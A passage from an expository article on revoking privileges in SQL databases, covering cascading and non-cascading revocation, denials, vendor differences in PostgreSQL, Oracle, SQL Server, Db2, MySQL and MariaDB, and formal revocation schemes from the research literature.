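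The single chain is easy to try in PostgreSQL. This script should be run by a superuser, on a test database, in the command-line client psql:

```sql
CREATE ROLE a;
CREATE ROLE b;
CREATE ROLE d;
CREATE TABLE t (id int);
ALTER TABLE t OWNER TO a;

SET ROLE a;
GRANT SELECT ON t TO b WITH GRANT OPTION;
SET ROLE b;
GRANT SELECT ON t TO d;

SET ROLE a;
SELECT relacl FROM pg_class WHERE relname = 't';
REVOKE SELECT ON t FROM b RESTRICT;   -- fails
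REVOKE SELECT ON t FROM b CASCADE;    -- succeeds
SELECT relacl FROM pg_class WHERE relname = 't';
RESET ROLE;
```

The first query on `relacl` prints the table's access list, which includes the entries `b=r*/a` and `d=r/b`. The letter `r` stands for reading, the asterisk marks the grant option, and the name after the slash is the grantor. The RESTRICT command then fails with the message "dependent privileges exist" and a hint to use CASCADE. After the CASCADE command, only the owner's entry is left.

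### How five databases differ

A database can conform to the core of the standard without implementing recursive revocation. Microsoft reproduces the relevant rules from the 2011 edition, in which CASCADE and GRANT OPTION FOR belong to an optional feature called "Extended REVOKE statement". Without that feature, users can revoke privileges only on objects in their own schema (a named group of tables and other objects), and cannot revoke a privilege that another user holds with the grant option, so recursive revocation never arises. O'Reilly's *REVOKE Statement*, an older reference entry, lists Db2, MySQL, Oracle, PostgreSQL and SQL Server all as "Supported, with variations", which is true but understates how much they vary.

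**PostgreSQL** is the closest of the five to the standard. It assumes RESTRICT if the revoker gives no keyword, and it records who granted each privilege but not when. After deleting a grant, it checks whether the grantee still has the grant option from anyone else and stops if so, which is simpler than searching from the owner. Griffiths and Wade rejected this rule because two users could keep each other authorized. PostgreSQL guards against this by refusing to let Y give X the grant option if Y's own grant option depends entirely on X. Mimer SQL is a smaller commercial database whose manual page, *REVOKE ACCESS PRIVILEGE*, describes a similar test. Its cascade starts once a user has lost the last instance of a privilege with the grant option.

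*REVOKE's CASCADE protection doesn't work with INHERITed table owners* (Champion, 2026), a bug report from June 2026, describes a case where this kind of check went wrong. A user, bob, was a member of the role admins, which owned a table. The admins role granted bob all privileges on the table with the grant option, and bob then granted them to himself. Revoking the first grant with RESTRICT should have failed because bob's grant to himself depended on it. Instead, the command succeeded and left bob's grant in place without the grant it depended on. Champion suspects that the check counted the privileges bob had as a member of admins. When the test was repeated on a table that admins did not own, the command failed as it should.

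The leftover grant causes errors when someone restores the database from a backup, because bob no longer has the right to issue that grant. It could also become a security problem, because it would still let bob use the table if an administrator later removed him from admins. In August 2026, Reshke (2026) approved of a proposed fix but described a related case it did not cover, and thought PostgreSQL needed a second patch.

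PostgreSQL was slower to apply these rules to role membership. Naylor (2020), in *document deviation from standard on REVOKE ROLE*, proposed a warning in the manual that revoking a role would also undo other people's grants of it. Before version 16, PostgreSQL did not track which membership grants depended on others, and CASCADE had no effect on them. Since version 16, it has tracked these dependencies, and revoking a role works much like revoking a privilege on a table.

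Another recent change, listed in a June 2026 draft of the release notes for version 19 (PostgreSQL, 2026), lets GRANT and REVOKE name the role on whose authority the command acts, using the clause GRANTED BY. Version 19 came out on November 19, 2026, according to PostgreSQL's *Release Notes* (2026). The clause matters when a user belongs to several roles that could each have made the grant. The manual for version 18.3 warns that such a user may revoke the wrong privileges, or none.

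**Oracle Database** has different rules for object privileges and system privileges. An object privilege, such as the right to read T, applies to a particular object. A system privilege, such as the right to create tables or to read any table in the database, applies more widely.

In Oracle, revoking an object privilege always cascades, and the command has no RESTRICT option. According to the version 11g reference, when a user loses a privilege, the database immediately takes it from anyone to whom that user granted it. The database also marks the user's views of the object as invalid, and the user's stored procedures that rely on the privilege stop working. The revoker has to confirm the revocation only if it would delete constraints that the user created with the REFERENCES privilege, in which case the command must include the words CASCADE CONSTRAINTS.

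In Oracle, revoking a system privilege never cascades. If A gives B the right to create tables with the ADMIN OPTION, and B gives the same right to D, D keeps it when A revokes B's. According to Oracle's reference for version 12.2, anyone who has the privilege with the ADMIN OPTION can revoke it, even if they did not grant it. Oracle's list of system privileges has no column for the grantor, so the database cannot trace a chain of these grants. Oracle does record the grantor of an object privilege, and its reference for version 10g allows only the grantor, or someone with a special administrative privilege, to revoke it.

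This seems backwards for security, because system privileges are usually the more powerful ones. An administrator who revokes a dishonest colleague's system privileges has to find by hand everyone that colleague granted them to. However, a small group of administrators usually holds these privileges, and a cascade through that group could be very disruptive.

**Microsoft SQL Server** has a CASCADE option but no RESTRICT. If a user has a permission with the grant option, a command to revoke the permission fails unless it includes CASCADE. Unlike with RESTRICT, the command fails even if the user has never granted the permission to anyone, so the administrator can't tell from the error whether other users depend on it. Administrators who have to type CASCADE every time will probably do so without thinking, even when it removes access from a whole department. For the 2008 R2 and 2012 versions,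 Microsoft describes its support for the standard's optional feature as partial. SQL Server also has an AS clause, which names the user or role that gives the revoker the right to revoke.

SQL Server also has a DENY command, which is not in the SQL standard. Revoking a permission removes a grant, but denying it records a prohibition, which blocks D from reading T even if C has granted D the permission or D belongs to a role that has it. To issue the command, a user needs control of the table, so B could not use it against D in the running graph, but A could. If D has the permission with the grant option, A must write:

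```sql
DENY SELECT ON t TO d CASCADE;
```

Without CASCADE, the DENY command fails. With CASCADE, the people to whom D granted the permission also lose it. An administrator would want this if D had been selling salary data, but it makes DENY awkward for excluding only D. A denial does not apply to the table's owner, and a denial on a whole table does not override a grant on one of its columns. If the person who denied the permission later grants it to D, the grant replaces the denial.

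Products in the **IBM Db2** family handle revocation differently from one another. Db2 for z/OS, the mainframe version, cascades by default, but since version 10 it has also had an option to leave dependent grants in place. Like System R, it still considers when each grant was made, so in the running graph B's revocation of D's privilege cascades and C's does not.

Db2 for Linux, UNIX and Windows does not cascade revocations. Its REVOKE command removes a user's privilege no matter who granted it, and having the grant option is not enough to use the command. B could grant D access to T but could not revoke it without control of the table or a security administrator's authority. If A revokes D's privilege, D loses access even though both B and C had granted it, while E, F and G keep theirs.

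**MySQL** does not cascade either. It stores a user's privileges on a table in a single row, so a second grantor does not get a separate record. The row has columns for the grantor and the time, but MySQL does not use them. Anyone who has both the privilege and the grant option on the table can revoke the privilege from anyone else. When B revokes D's privilege, D loses it even though C also granted it, whereas under the standard D would have kept it. E, F and G are unaffected.

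The grant option is also broader in MySQL, because it covers every privilege that the user has on the table. A user who receives it along with the right to read can therefore pass on an insert privilege that someone else granted. According to the MySQL 8.3 manual, privileges on a table also remain after someone deletes the table, unlike in standard SQL, so the old grantees can use a new table created with the same name.

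| Product and version | Does revocation cascade? | Default | Is the grantor recorded? | Circular grants | Dependent objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL 18.3 | With CASCADE | Refuses if dependent grants exist | Yes | Refuses to pass the grant option back to someone on whom the grantor depends | Views remain but fail if their owner lacks access |
| Oracle 11g, object privileges | Always | Cascades | Yes | Refuses grants to oneself | Views become invalid, procedures stop working |
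| Oracle 12.2, system privileges | Never | Removes only the user's privilege | No | No chain to follow | Existing tables remain |
| SQL Server 2022 | With CASCADE | Refuses if the permission includes the grant option | Yes | Refuses grants to oneself or the owner | Views remain, with permissions checked on use |
| Db2 for z/OS 12 | Yes, unless told otherwise | Cascades | Yes, with the time | Counts only earlier sources | Drops views that lose their support |
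| Db2 11.5 for Linux, UNIX and Windows | No | Removes the user's grants from all grantors | Yes | No chain to follow | Views become inoperative |
| MySQL 8.3 | No | Removes only the user's privilege | Stored but unused | No chain to follow | Views remain but fail if their definer lacks access |

Even a database that cascades may remove something without checking whether another privilege supports it. The unresolved bug report *During revoke privilege, Derby does not look for replacement privilege* describes this problem in Apache Derby, a small open-source database. It concerns views, constraints and triggers (programs that run automatically when data changes). Derby ties each of these objects to one particular privilege when a user creates it. If that privilege is revoked, Derby drops the object without checking whether the user has another that would suffice, such as one granted to all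 users. The report classes this over-revocation as a major bug and a departure from the standard.

### Choosing a keyword

RESTRICT is useful when an administrator does not know what depends on a privilege, because it blocks the revocation if dependent grants exist and gives the administrator a chance to review them first. However, PostgreSQL's error message does not name those grants, so the administrator still has to find them in the access list. The list for one table also does not show which application would stop working if the grants were revoked.

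The larger problem is that a dependent grant can block an urgent revocation. Fujitsu, whose SESAM/SQL database supports both keywords, explains that the user who made a dependent grant must revoke it before a RESTRICT command can succeed. If A wants to remove B from the single chain for stealing data, A would first have to ask B to revoke D's privilege, and B has reason to delay. B could also grant the privilege to a friend to block the revocation. RESTRICT is therefore a poor choice when the revoker distrusts the grantee, and it would be dangerous as the only option.

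CASCADE needs no cooperation from B and takes effect at once, but it may interrupt legitimate work that D was doing. The administrator also cannot restore the deleted grants with one command, because each grantor has to make them again.

For a routine departure, an administrator can avoid most of this damage by replacing B's grants before revoking B's privilege. A first grants the privilege directly to D, with the grant option, and then revokes it from B with CASCADE. This also deletes B's grant to D, but D and everyone below D keep access through A's new grant. The method works in PostgreSQL because PostgreSQL ignores the order of the grants. Under System R's timestamp rule, the grants D had already made would disappear because they predate A's new one. RESTRICT would still block the revocation after the replacement, because B's old grant to D counts as a dependent.

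PostgreSQL administrators can also test a cascade before committing it, because GRANT and REVOKE can be rolled back. An administrator can begin a transaction, revoke with CASCADE, read the new access list, and then commit or roll back. Other users keep their access until the commit. Oracle and MySQL commit each GRANT or REVOKE automatically, so their administrators have to work out the consequences beforehand.

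## Revoking without cascade and denying with negative authorizations

Under System R's timestamp rule, a replacement grant comes too late to support the grants that its recipient has already made. Bertino and colleagues kept the timestamps and designed a command called non-cascading revocation. It makes replacement grants automatically and gives them the timestamps of the grants they replace.

Revocation without cascade is meant for ordinary events such as a promotion, after which a cascade would delete grants that people still need. Its proponents argued that a database should offer both cascading and noncascading revocation.

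### Reissuing grants in the revoker's name

Deleting one grant and leaving all the later ones alone is the easiest way to avoid a cascade, but it can leave a grant that nobody has the right to revoke. If the deleted grant was D's only source for the privilege, D's grant to E would have no support. D would lose the right to revoke it along with the privilege, and the model does not let anyone else revoke D's grants.

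Non-cascading revocation therefore gives such grants a new grantor. When B revokes D's privilege, the database does the following:

1. It finds B's grants of the privilege to D.
2. It finds every grant of the privilege that D made after receiving it from B, and adds a copy with B as the grantor. The copy keeps the original recipient, time and grant option. The database skips any grant that D made to B, since B would otherwise be granting the privilege to itself.
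3. It runs an ordinary cascading revocation of B's grants to D.

If S is the set of grants before the revocation and R is the set of copies, the new state is cascade(S ∪ R).

Like System R's cascade, this in effect changes history. It produces the state that would exist if B had made D's later grants instead of giving D the privilege.

The copies keep the original times so that users further down the chain don't lose their privileges. E granted the privilege to G at time 80. If B revoked at time 90 and the copied grant to E had that time, E's only source would be later than E's grant to G, and the cascade in step 3 would delete G's privilege. Backdating the copy causes no inconsistency, because B must have held the privilege before giving it to D, and D must have held it before giving it to E. The times therefore still increase along the new chain.

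The table shows what happens in the running graph if either B or C revokes D's privilege without cascade.

| Step | B revokes its grant to D | C revokes its grant to D |
|---|---|---|
| Grant that the revoker withdraws | B to D (40) | C to D (60) |
| Copies added | B to E (50), B to F (70) | C to F (70) |
| Other grants that the cascade deletes | D to E (50) | none |
| Who loses the privilege | nobody | nobody |

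When B revokes, E keeps the privilege through the copy in B's name, which also supports E's grant to G. Because of C's grant to D, D can still read the table and D's original grant to F remains valid, so F ends up with two grants.

When C revokes without cascade, the database copies only D's grant to F, which makes C a second source for F. D made its grant to E at time 50, before C had given D anything, so that grant cannot have relied on C. Even an ordinary cascade by C would not have removed anyone below D. If B later revoked D's privilege with an ordinary cascade, D, E and G would lose access but F would keep it through C, even though C had only wanted to withdraw the privilege from D.

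If D is leaving the payroll team, B and C should both revoke D's privilege. Two ordinary cascades would remove the privilege from D, E, F and G. Two non-cascading revocations, in either order, would remove it only from D. E and G would then depend on B, so A could still remove their access by revoking B's privilege with a cascade.

Revoking without cascade is a poor choice if D has been stealing data. D could grant access to several friends the day before B revokes D's privilege, and they would all keep their access, with B now recorded as the grantor.

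Bertino and colleagues extend the method to views. In the earlier example, B's cascading revocation deleted D's view of T and the summary view that H had built on it. With a non-cascading revocation, B becomes a joint owner of D's view and the grantor of H's access to it, so H can keep using both views. A view with several owners is deleted only when the last owner drops it. However, B can take over only a view that B could have defined at the time. If D's view combined T with a table of bonuses that B had no right to read, H would lose access.

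Db2 for z/OS has an option to leave dependent grants in place, but it solves only part of the problem. According to IBM's *REVOKE statement (table or view privileges)*, losing a privilege can still invalidate a user's packages (compiled database programs), and the database may drop objects that the user needed the privilege to create. BMC's *Revoking privileges on specific objects* describes a Db2 administration tool that comes closer to reissuing, because the administrator names a new grantor for the grants that would otherwise cascade. The 1997 design always makes the revoker the new grantor, whereas the tool's administrator could name D's successor, who probably knows why E and F need access.

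### Responsibility for reissued grants

After a non-cascading revocation, the catalog shows that B granted the privilege to E at time 50 and to F at time 70. B made neither grant and may never have heard of E or F. If F later leaks the salary data, an investigator who checks the catalog will trace F's access to B.

Bertino and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest two remedies. The database could show the revoker which grants it will reissue in the revoker's name, or it could keep a log of who originally made each grant. They return to the log at the end of their paper because reissuing a grant removes the original grantor's name from the catalog, and the log would preserve it.

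A notice helps B if it arrives while B can still cancel the command and choose an ordinary cascade, while a log helps the investigator see that D chose F. Neither remedy changes who can act on the grants afterwards. Only B can now revoke E's privilege, although D's replacement is more likely than B to notice when E no longer needs it. It is probably best to use both remedies and let the revoker transfer the grants to someone better placed to manage them.

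Even when no grant is reissued, the grantor recorded in a catalog is not always the person who typed the command. The manual page *GRANT and REVOKE* for Firebird, another open-source database, describes a clause that registers someone else as the grantor. SQL Server's AS clause has a similar effect on denials. In an example from Microsoft's *DENY (Transact-SQL)*, Mary denies Steven a permission and the catalog records Raul as the denier. A log would be useful in these systems too.

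### Denials and blocked grants

B's revocation, with or without cascade, leaves D able to read the table through C and does not prevent a new grant to D. To keep D out, B needs the second extension that Bertino and colleagues propose, the *negative authorization*, a recorded denial of one privilege on one table to one user or group. It overrides every positive grant of that privilege to the user, except the owner's original privileges.

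They considered two simpler designs, in which nobody could have a grant and a denial of the same privilege at once. In the first, B's denial would delete any grants D already had. This would let B remove C's grant, but the model allows users to revoke only grants they made themselves. In the second, the database would reject B's denial if D already had a grant, so C's grant would stop B from issuing a denial that B had the authority to issue. They therefore let grants and denials coexist. The denial *blocks* the grants, which stay in the catalog but have no effect.

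Suppose B denies D the select privilege at time 90. This blocks both of D's grants, the one from B and the one from C. The model gives each blocked grant g a *blocking time*:

bt(g) = max(time of g, time of the earliest denial that blocks g)

Both of D's grants have a blocking time of 90. If A doesn't know about the denial and grants D the privilege at time 100, the database records the grant but blocks it immediately, so its blocking time is 100.

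The database needs the blocking time to decide which of D's grants remain valid. A blocked grant can still support grants that D made before that time, but not later ones. D's grants to E at time 50 and to F at time 70 therefore remain valid, and the database would refuse a grant that D attempted at time 95.

D cannot revoke anything either. In this model, the grant option lets its holder both grant the privilege and revoke those grants, and the denial blocks every grant that gave D this option. B cannot deny D only the right to share the table while still letting D read it. B also cannot deny access to just one view of a table. If two views of T overlapped and D had access to one but a denial on the other, the database would have to compare their queries to decide which rows to withhold. Bertino and colleagues considered this impractical, so they allow denials only on the underlying tables.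 A denial on T prevents D from reading any view built on it.

B lifts the denial by revoking it, which causes no cascade because nothing can depend on a denial. D's blocked grants start working again, including the one A made at time 100. If C had also denied D the privilege, D would stay blocked until C lifted that denial too.

This lets B suspend D's access temporarily, for example during an investigation. To suspend D with ordinary revocations, B and C would both have to revoke their grants, which would also remove access from E, F and G. B, C, D and E would then all have to make their grants again if the investigation cleared D. With a denial, B issues one command at the start and another at the end, and only D loses access in between. A denial issued by mistake is equally easy to correct.

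Denials are also useful for permanent exceptions. An administrator can grant a privilege to a group and deny it to one member, instead of granting it to everyone else individually. MariaDB, an open-source database derived from MySQL, added denials in version 13.1. This version became stable in November 2026, as Descamps (2026) announced in *MariaDB 13.1 Is Now Stable and 13.2 Reaches RC*. MariaDB Foundation's *MariaDB 13.1 Feature in Focus* gives the example of a reporting user who should be able to read every table in a shop's database except one that contains customer secrets. Without denials, an administrator has to grant access to each of the other tables and remember to do the same for each new one.

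### When a denial disappears

Like a grant, a denial needs support. B can deny D the privilege only while B holds it with the grant option, and a cascade that removes B's authority also removes B's denials. Suppose B denies D the privilege at time 90 because D has been selling salary data. B later changes jobs, and A, who may not know about the denial, revokes B's privilege with an ordinary cascade. The denial disappears and C's grant to D takes effect again, so D can read the salaries. E and G, who have done nothing wrong, lose their access.

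A non-cascading revocation by A would avoid this. In Bertino and colleagues' full definition, the database reissues denials as well as grants in A's name, so D would remain blocked.

In a system with only positive grants, losing a record can lock people out but cannot let anyone in, whereas losing a denial can give someone access they should not have. A MariaDB bug report on a July 2026 development build describes an example. The code for denials reused the code for grants, which sends a command to the server's replicas (copies of the database) only if the whole command succeeds. A denial could therefore fail to reach a replica, and in the report's test a user could read a table there when the query should have failed.

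### People below a blocked user

A denial in the 1997 model affects only the user who receives it, or the members if the recipient is a group. When B denies D the privilege, E, F and G can still read the table and share it. Bertino and colleagues thought that blocking them automatically might not be desirable. To block them as well, B has to issue a separate denial for each.

This suits a suspension in which nobody doubts D's past decisions, but it leaves nobody to manage D's grants. If F moves to a different team and should lose the privilege, D cannot revoke it, and the model allows nobody else to revoke that particular grant. B could deny F the privilege. Otherwise B and C would both have to revoke D's privilege with cascade, which would delete the grants that the suspension was meant to preserve.

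*ResidualAuth* (2026), which concerns delegation among AI language agents, defines a persistent-edge rule that also suspends people further down. When a grantor loses authority, the grants it has made stay in the graph but become dormant, and they can start working again if the grantor regains authority. If B and C revoked D's privilege under this rule, E, F and G would lose access, and a single new grant to D would restore all three. This seems better than the 1997 rule when D's decisions are suspect, because B doesn't have to find everyone below D. But it interrupts more work if the suspicion is wrong.

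A denial can block other users' privileges, but not those that the owner, A, received on creating the table. Every chain of grants starts with A, so A can always revoke the first grant in a chain and let a cascade remove the grants that depend on it. If a denial could block A, the other grantors might be blocked as well, and then nobody could remove the grants below them.

### Misuse of the power to deny

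Anyone who has the privilege with the grant option can deny it to anyone except the owner. Bertino and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this may be too permissive. In the running graph, it could cause serious problems.

G received the privilege last and is furthest from the owner. At time 90, G denies it to B, C, D, E and F, so only A and G can now read the table. E could have revoked G's privilege before that, but the denial has taken away E's right to do so, and B, C and D can't help either. If E had issued a denial against G first, G would have been unable to act. In a dispute between two people with the grant option, the first to issue a denial therefore has a large advantage, whatever their positions in the graph.

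A is exempt but has no easy remedy, because only G can revoke G's denials. If A denies G the privilege, matters get worse. The five denials remain valid because G made them before being blocked, and G can no longer lift them, even if A persuades G to cooperate.

Short of deleting the table, A has to remove G's authority, which comes through B, D and E, by revoking B's privilege with an ordinary cascade. A non-cascading revocation would not work because it would preserve the chain that supports G. The cascade deletes G's privilege and all five denials, and C, D and F regain access. The owner's exemption makes this recovery possible, but B and E, who are innocent, lose the privilege until A and D grant it to them again.

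Bertino and colleagues suggest separate privileges for administering grants and denials, so that an owner can closely control who may deny access, but do not include them in their model. *A decentralized temporal authorization model*, which adds time limits to authorizations, also lets anyone with the grant option issue denials and mentions separate administration only as a possible extension.

If denying access required a separate privilege, A could let G share the table without letting G deny it to anyone. SQL Server similarly requires control of the table, not just the grant option, to use its DENY command. The Andrew File System, an earlier network file system that Bertino and colleagues discuss, was stricter and let only a file's owner grant or revoke access to it. These restrictions slow down denials in an emergency. If B discovered that D was stealing data, B would have to ask A to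 act. A could give B and C the right to issue denials, but they could then use it against each other.

MariaDB did not adopt a separate privilege for denials. According to MariaDB's *DENY*, a user needs only the grant option and the privilege in question to issue or lift a denial. Unlike in the 1997 model, such a user can lift a denial that someone else issued. MariaDB exempts no account from denials, and a single command can deny a privilege to every account on the server, including root, the main administrator. Ordinary users cannot see the denials against them, so a user denied access by mistake or malice may have trouble finding out why.

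As a safeguard, MariaDB lets anyone who can update the table where the server stores its privileges lift a denial that covers every account. But this fails if the update privilege itself is denied to all accounts across the whole server. An administrator then has to delete the stored entry directly, which also removes every other denial that applied to all accounts. According to the feature's MariaDB design record, the developers considered a special privilege to ignore denials but left it out, reasoning that a sufficiently privileged administrator could lift a mistaken denial or restart the server with its privilege checks turned off. Restarting keeps a malicious denial from being permanent, but it takes the database offline, whereas an owner who is exempt from denials can start repairing the damage while the database is still running.

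## Classifying revocations by propagation, dominance, resilience and grant dependency

System R's cascade, the reissued grants of 1997 and the various kinds of denial are hard to compare because each belongs to a particular database design. *Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies such designs by their effect on the grant graph, using three properties: *propagation* to people below the target, *dominance* over other people's grants to the target, and *resilience* against new grants. Each property has two possible values, giving eight combinations, called revocation schemes.

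Hagström and colleagues require every grant to have support but do not record when it was made. A chain from the owner therefore counts as support in whatever order its grants came, as under SQL's reachability rule. Unlike SQL's grants, theirs also specify whether the grantee may issue denials. In the formal version by Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum (2019), in *Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"*, this setting is separate from the one for whether the grantee may pass the privilege on. Bertino and colleagues had suggested this separation but left it out of their model.

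### Propagation

A *local* revocation takes the privilege only from its target, while a *global* one also affects people who depend on the target. Suppose D revokes E's privilege in the running graph by deleting its grant to E. D is E's only source, and E has granted the privilege to G.

With a global deletion, the system removes D's grant to E and then every grant whose grantor has lost the right to make it, so E and G both lose the privilege. A local deletion should remove it only from E. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, break this into three steps:

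1. The system deletes D's grant to E.
2. If E can no longer grant the privilege, the system deletes all of E's grants.
3. The system replaces each grant deleted in step 2 with one from D to the same person.

G now has the privilege from D. Anyone G had granted it to would keep it, because G's grants still have support. In *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, Aucher, Barker and colleagues state the requirement as a condition on the outcome. Everyone except the target must keep the permissions they had, though some may have a different grantor.

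Propagation makes no difference if the target can still grant the privilege after the revocation. When B deletes its grant to D, D still has C's grant, so D's grants to E and F don't change under either local or global revocation.

A target can also lose only some of their rights. Suppose B allowed D to share the privilege and issue denials, C allowed D only to share it, and D passed both rights on to E. If B then deletes its grant globally, the system replaces D's grant to E with the strongest one D can still make, so E can still read and share the table but can no longer deny anyone access. In a local deletion, B also gives E a new grant with both rights, so E loses nothing.

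### Dominance

In a *weak* revocation, the revoker withdraws only their own grant to the target. In a *strong* revocation, the system also removes any grants the target received from grantors who depend on the revoker. A grantor depends on the revoker if every chain of grants from the owner to that grantor passes through the revoker.

Suppose A also grants D the privilege directly at time 90 and later revokes that grant. If the revocation is weak, D keeps the privilege through B and C. If it is strong, D also loses the grants from B and C, because both received their authority from A, and D has no source left. If the strong revocation is local, A takes over D's grants to E and F, so only D loses access. If it is global, D, E, F and G all lose access. A strong global deletion also repeats the dependence test for each person further down the chain who loses the privilege.

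B would gain nothing by strongly revoking its own grant to D. C's grant would survive because C's authority comes from A without passing through B. This seems right, since B never had any authority over C.

Every chain of grants starts with the owner, A, so A's strong revocation, unlike another user's, always removes the target's access. Under Griffiths and Wade's prose test, every revocation by an owner would have that effect, whereas here A can choose a weak revocation instead.

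### Resilience

The remaining choice is between deleting grants and issuing a negative authorization. If D deletes its grant to E and F grants E the privilege a week later, E can read the table again, because the deletion left no record that could block the new grant.

If D issues a denial instead, the outcome depends on how the system resolves conflicts between grants and denials. Hagström and colleagues leave this open and consider two rules.

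If denials take precedence, D's denial blocks every grant to E, including F's new one, until D lifts it. Even a weak denial then overrides all other grantors, so weak and strong denials have the same effect. Only six of the eight schemes then differ in practice, because the four deletions remain distinct but the four denials reduce to two.

If grants take precedence, a weak denial by D blocks only D's own grants to E, so F can give E access again. A strong denial also blocks grants from people who depend on D. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* gives the example of Alice, who distrusts Bob and wants to keep him from accessing a file even if someone she authorized tries to grant him access. In the running graph, F's authority comes entirely through D, so D's strong denial blocks F's grant to E, but it would not block a grant from C, who is independent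 of D. A strong denial by A would block both grants.

Denials are useful for temporary revocations, as in the 1997 model, even if they do not block later grants. If D denies E the privilege globally, E's grant to G stops working but stays in the records. Once D lifts the denial, E and G have access again.

Lifting a local denial also requires deleting the replacement grants it caused. While E is blocked, G relies on a replacement grant from D. If that grant remained after D lifted the denial, G would have two sources of access, and E could no longer remove G's access. The 2014 paper solves this by labeling each replacement with the denial that caused it and deleting the two together.

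### The eight schemes compared

The table shows how each scheme handles A's revocation of D's privilege, with A's direct grant from time 90 in place. Grants are assumed to take precedence so that all eight schemes remain distinct. "Delete" and "negative" are the usual names for revoking by deletion and by denial.

| Scheme | Effect | Who loses access in the example | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
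| Weak local delete | Deletes the revoker's grant. The revoker takes over any grants that the target can no longer support. | nobody | D leaves A's project, but colleagues may still need D's help |
| Weak global delete | Deletes the revoker's grant and any later grants left without support | nobody | A finds an old grant to someone A does not remember |
| Strong local delete | Also deletes dependent grantors' grants to the target. The revoker takes over the target's grants. | D | D moves to another department on good terms |
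| Strong global delete | Deletes the same grants to the target, and later grants that relied on them | D, E, F, G | A hears a rumor that D took a bribe, and will let colleagues restore access if they know it is false |
| Weak local negative | Blocks the revoker's grant. Replacement grants protect people below. | nobody | A suspends its own grant while D is on leave |
| Weak global negative | Blocks the revoker's grant and any later grants left without support | nobody | A suspends its own grant during an inquiry and lets other grantors decide for themselves |
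| Strong local negative | Also blocks dependent grantors' grants to the target. Replacement grants protect people below. | D | D is about to join a rival company, but D's past decisions were sound |
| Strong global negative | Blocks the same grants to the target, and later grants that relied on them | D, E, F, G | D has leaked data to an outsider |

The forgotten grant, the rumor, the rival company and the leak come from Ambrossio, who matched them to a revised set of schemes. The table lists each under the closest scheme from 2001. The other uses in the table follow from the definitions.

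None of the weak schemes removes anyone's access here, because B and C still support D. According to Aucher and colleagues, a weak global deletion still suits a revoker who has lost trust in the target, and therefore in the people the target trusted, but is content to let other grantors judge for themselves. If those grantors all revoke too, the privilege disappears. If denials took precedence, the two weak negative schemes would remove as much access as the strong ones.

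An administrator may find it easier to specify who should lose access than to choose among the eight revocation schemes. Cramer, Baniasadi and Van Hertum formally specified what each scheme does, and a reasoning system called IDP can use their specification to work backwards from the desired result. For example, A could specify that D should lose the privilege and E should keep it, and IDP would find the revocations that achieve this. Cramer and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept.

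### Where the earlier designs fit

Hagström and colleagues based their classification on existing database designs, including System R's cascade and the 1997 model, but several of these fit it only approximately.

SQL's CASCADE is the closest match. It is a weak global deletion because it removes the revoker's own grant and then any grants that no longer trace back to the owner. SQL also deletes views and constraints, but the classification covers only grants. RESTRICT does not correspond to any scheme because it determines whether a command may run at all. When a RESTRICT command succeeds, no other grant has lost its support, so local and global deletion would have had the same result.

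System R's cascade is also weak and global and works by deletion, but its timestamp rule can make it remove more privileges. When B revokes its grant to D in the original running graph, nobody loses the privilege under a weak global deletion without that rule, but E and G lose it under System R. Two systems with the same classification can therefore leave different users with access.

The non-cascading revocation of 1997 belongs with weak local deletion, since both put the revoker's name on grants that would otherwise disappear. The 1997 command copies every grant that D made after receiving B's, even if D still has another source, but in a weak local deletion B takes over D's grants only if D can no longer support them. With weak local deletion, D therefore continues to manage E and F's access on C's authority after B revokes, which seems preferable if D is still working with them.

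The disadvantage arises when B and C both revoke D's privilege because D is leaving. Under weak local deletion, whoever revokes second becomes the grantor for both E and F. If C is second, C becomes responsible for E, even though D granted E the privilege before C had granted D anything. Under the 1997 rule, E's new grant comes from B regardless of who revokes first, and F receives one grant from B and one from C.

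In the 1997 model, denials are local and take precedence over grants. If D is denied the privilege, D's earlier grants to E and F stay in effect in D's name, but nobody can revoke them while D is blocked. In the local negative schemes of 2001, a grant works only while its grantor has a working chain of grants from the owner. If B denies D the privilege and denials take precedence, E and F therefore need replacement grants from B to keep their access. B can then remove F's access while D is suspended.

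MySQL's revocation overrides more grantors than either strong deletion does, because when B revokes D's access, D loses it even though C, who is independent of B, also granted it. The revocation is also local, but it leaves the grants below D without support, which the classification does not allow.

### Grant dependency

Research on delegating roles adds a fourth property, *grant dependency*, which determines who may revoke a grant. Revocation is grant-dependent if only the person who made the grant may revoke it, and grant-independent if other authorized people may too. Either rule can be combined with any of the eight schemes, which gives sixteen combinations.

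If a grant-independent rule lets the owner revoke grants, A can delete D's grant to F directly instead of withdrawing authority further up the graph. F then loses the privilege, just as if D had revoked it. Who revokes the grant does not affect whether people below F lose access or whether someone can grant F the privilege again.

Grant-independent revocation is easy to confuse with strong revocation, because both let one person remove another's grant. But a strong revocation starts with a grant that the revoker made. In the original running graph, A has made no grant to D, so A has nothing to revoke from D, strongly or weakly, under a grant-dependent rule, which lets people revoke only grants they made themselves. Under a grant-independent rule, A could delete B's grant to D and leave C's in place, which would be a weak revocation of a grant A had not made. With A's direct grant from time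 90 added, A could strongly revoke that grant and so remove all three of D's grants, even under a grant-dependent rule.

The eight schemes are defined for a revoker who is also the grantor, so combining the two ideas requires deciding which of them to use when they differ. Suppose A strongly revokes B's grant to D. The system also removes C's grant if it looks for grantors who depend on A, but not if it looks for grantors who depend on B. A local revocation that removed D's last source would raise a similar problem, since the replacement grants to E and F could be in A's name or B's. A seems the better choice in both cases, because A made the decision to revoke and B may be unavailable, which is one of the main reasons to let someone else revoke.

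The same question arises when someone wants to lift a denial. On this point the 1997 model is grant-dependent and MariaDB is grant-independent.

### Revocation with authority certificates

A database can apply all these rules because one catalog holds every grant. Other systems use *authority certificates*, digital documents that give the recipient a permission or the authority to issue certificates to others. Aucher and colleagues describe a simplified model of such a system. When someone asks to use a resource, a verifier, such as the server that holds the resource, checks for a valid chain of authority from the resource's owner to the requester.

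Firozabadi and Sergot (2002) applied the three original properties to their earlier certificate framework in *Revocation schemes for delegated authorities*. A companion paper, *Revocation in the privilege calculus*, expresses the rules as a logic program that works out which privileges a set of certificates and revocations creates or destroys. Propagation was straightforward to specify. They could also encode dominance, but it raised questions they left for future work. They concluded that resilience did not apply to their framework.

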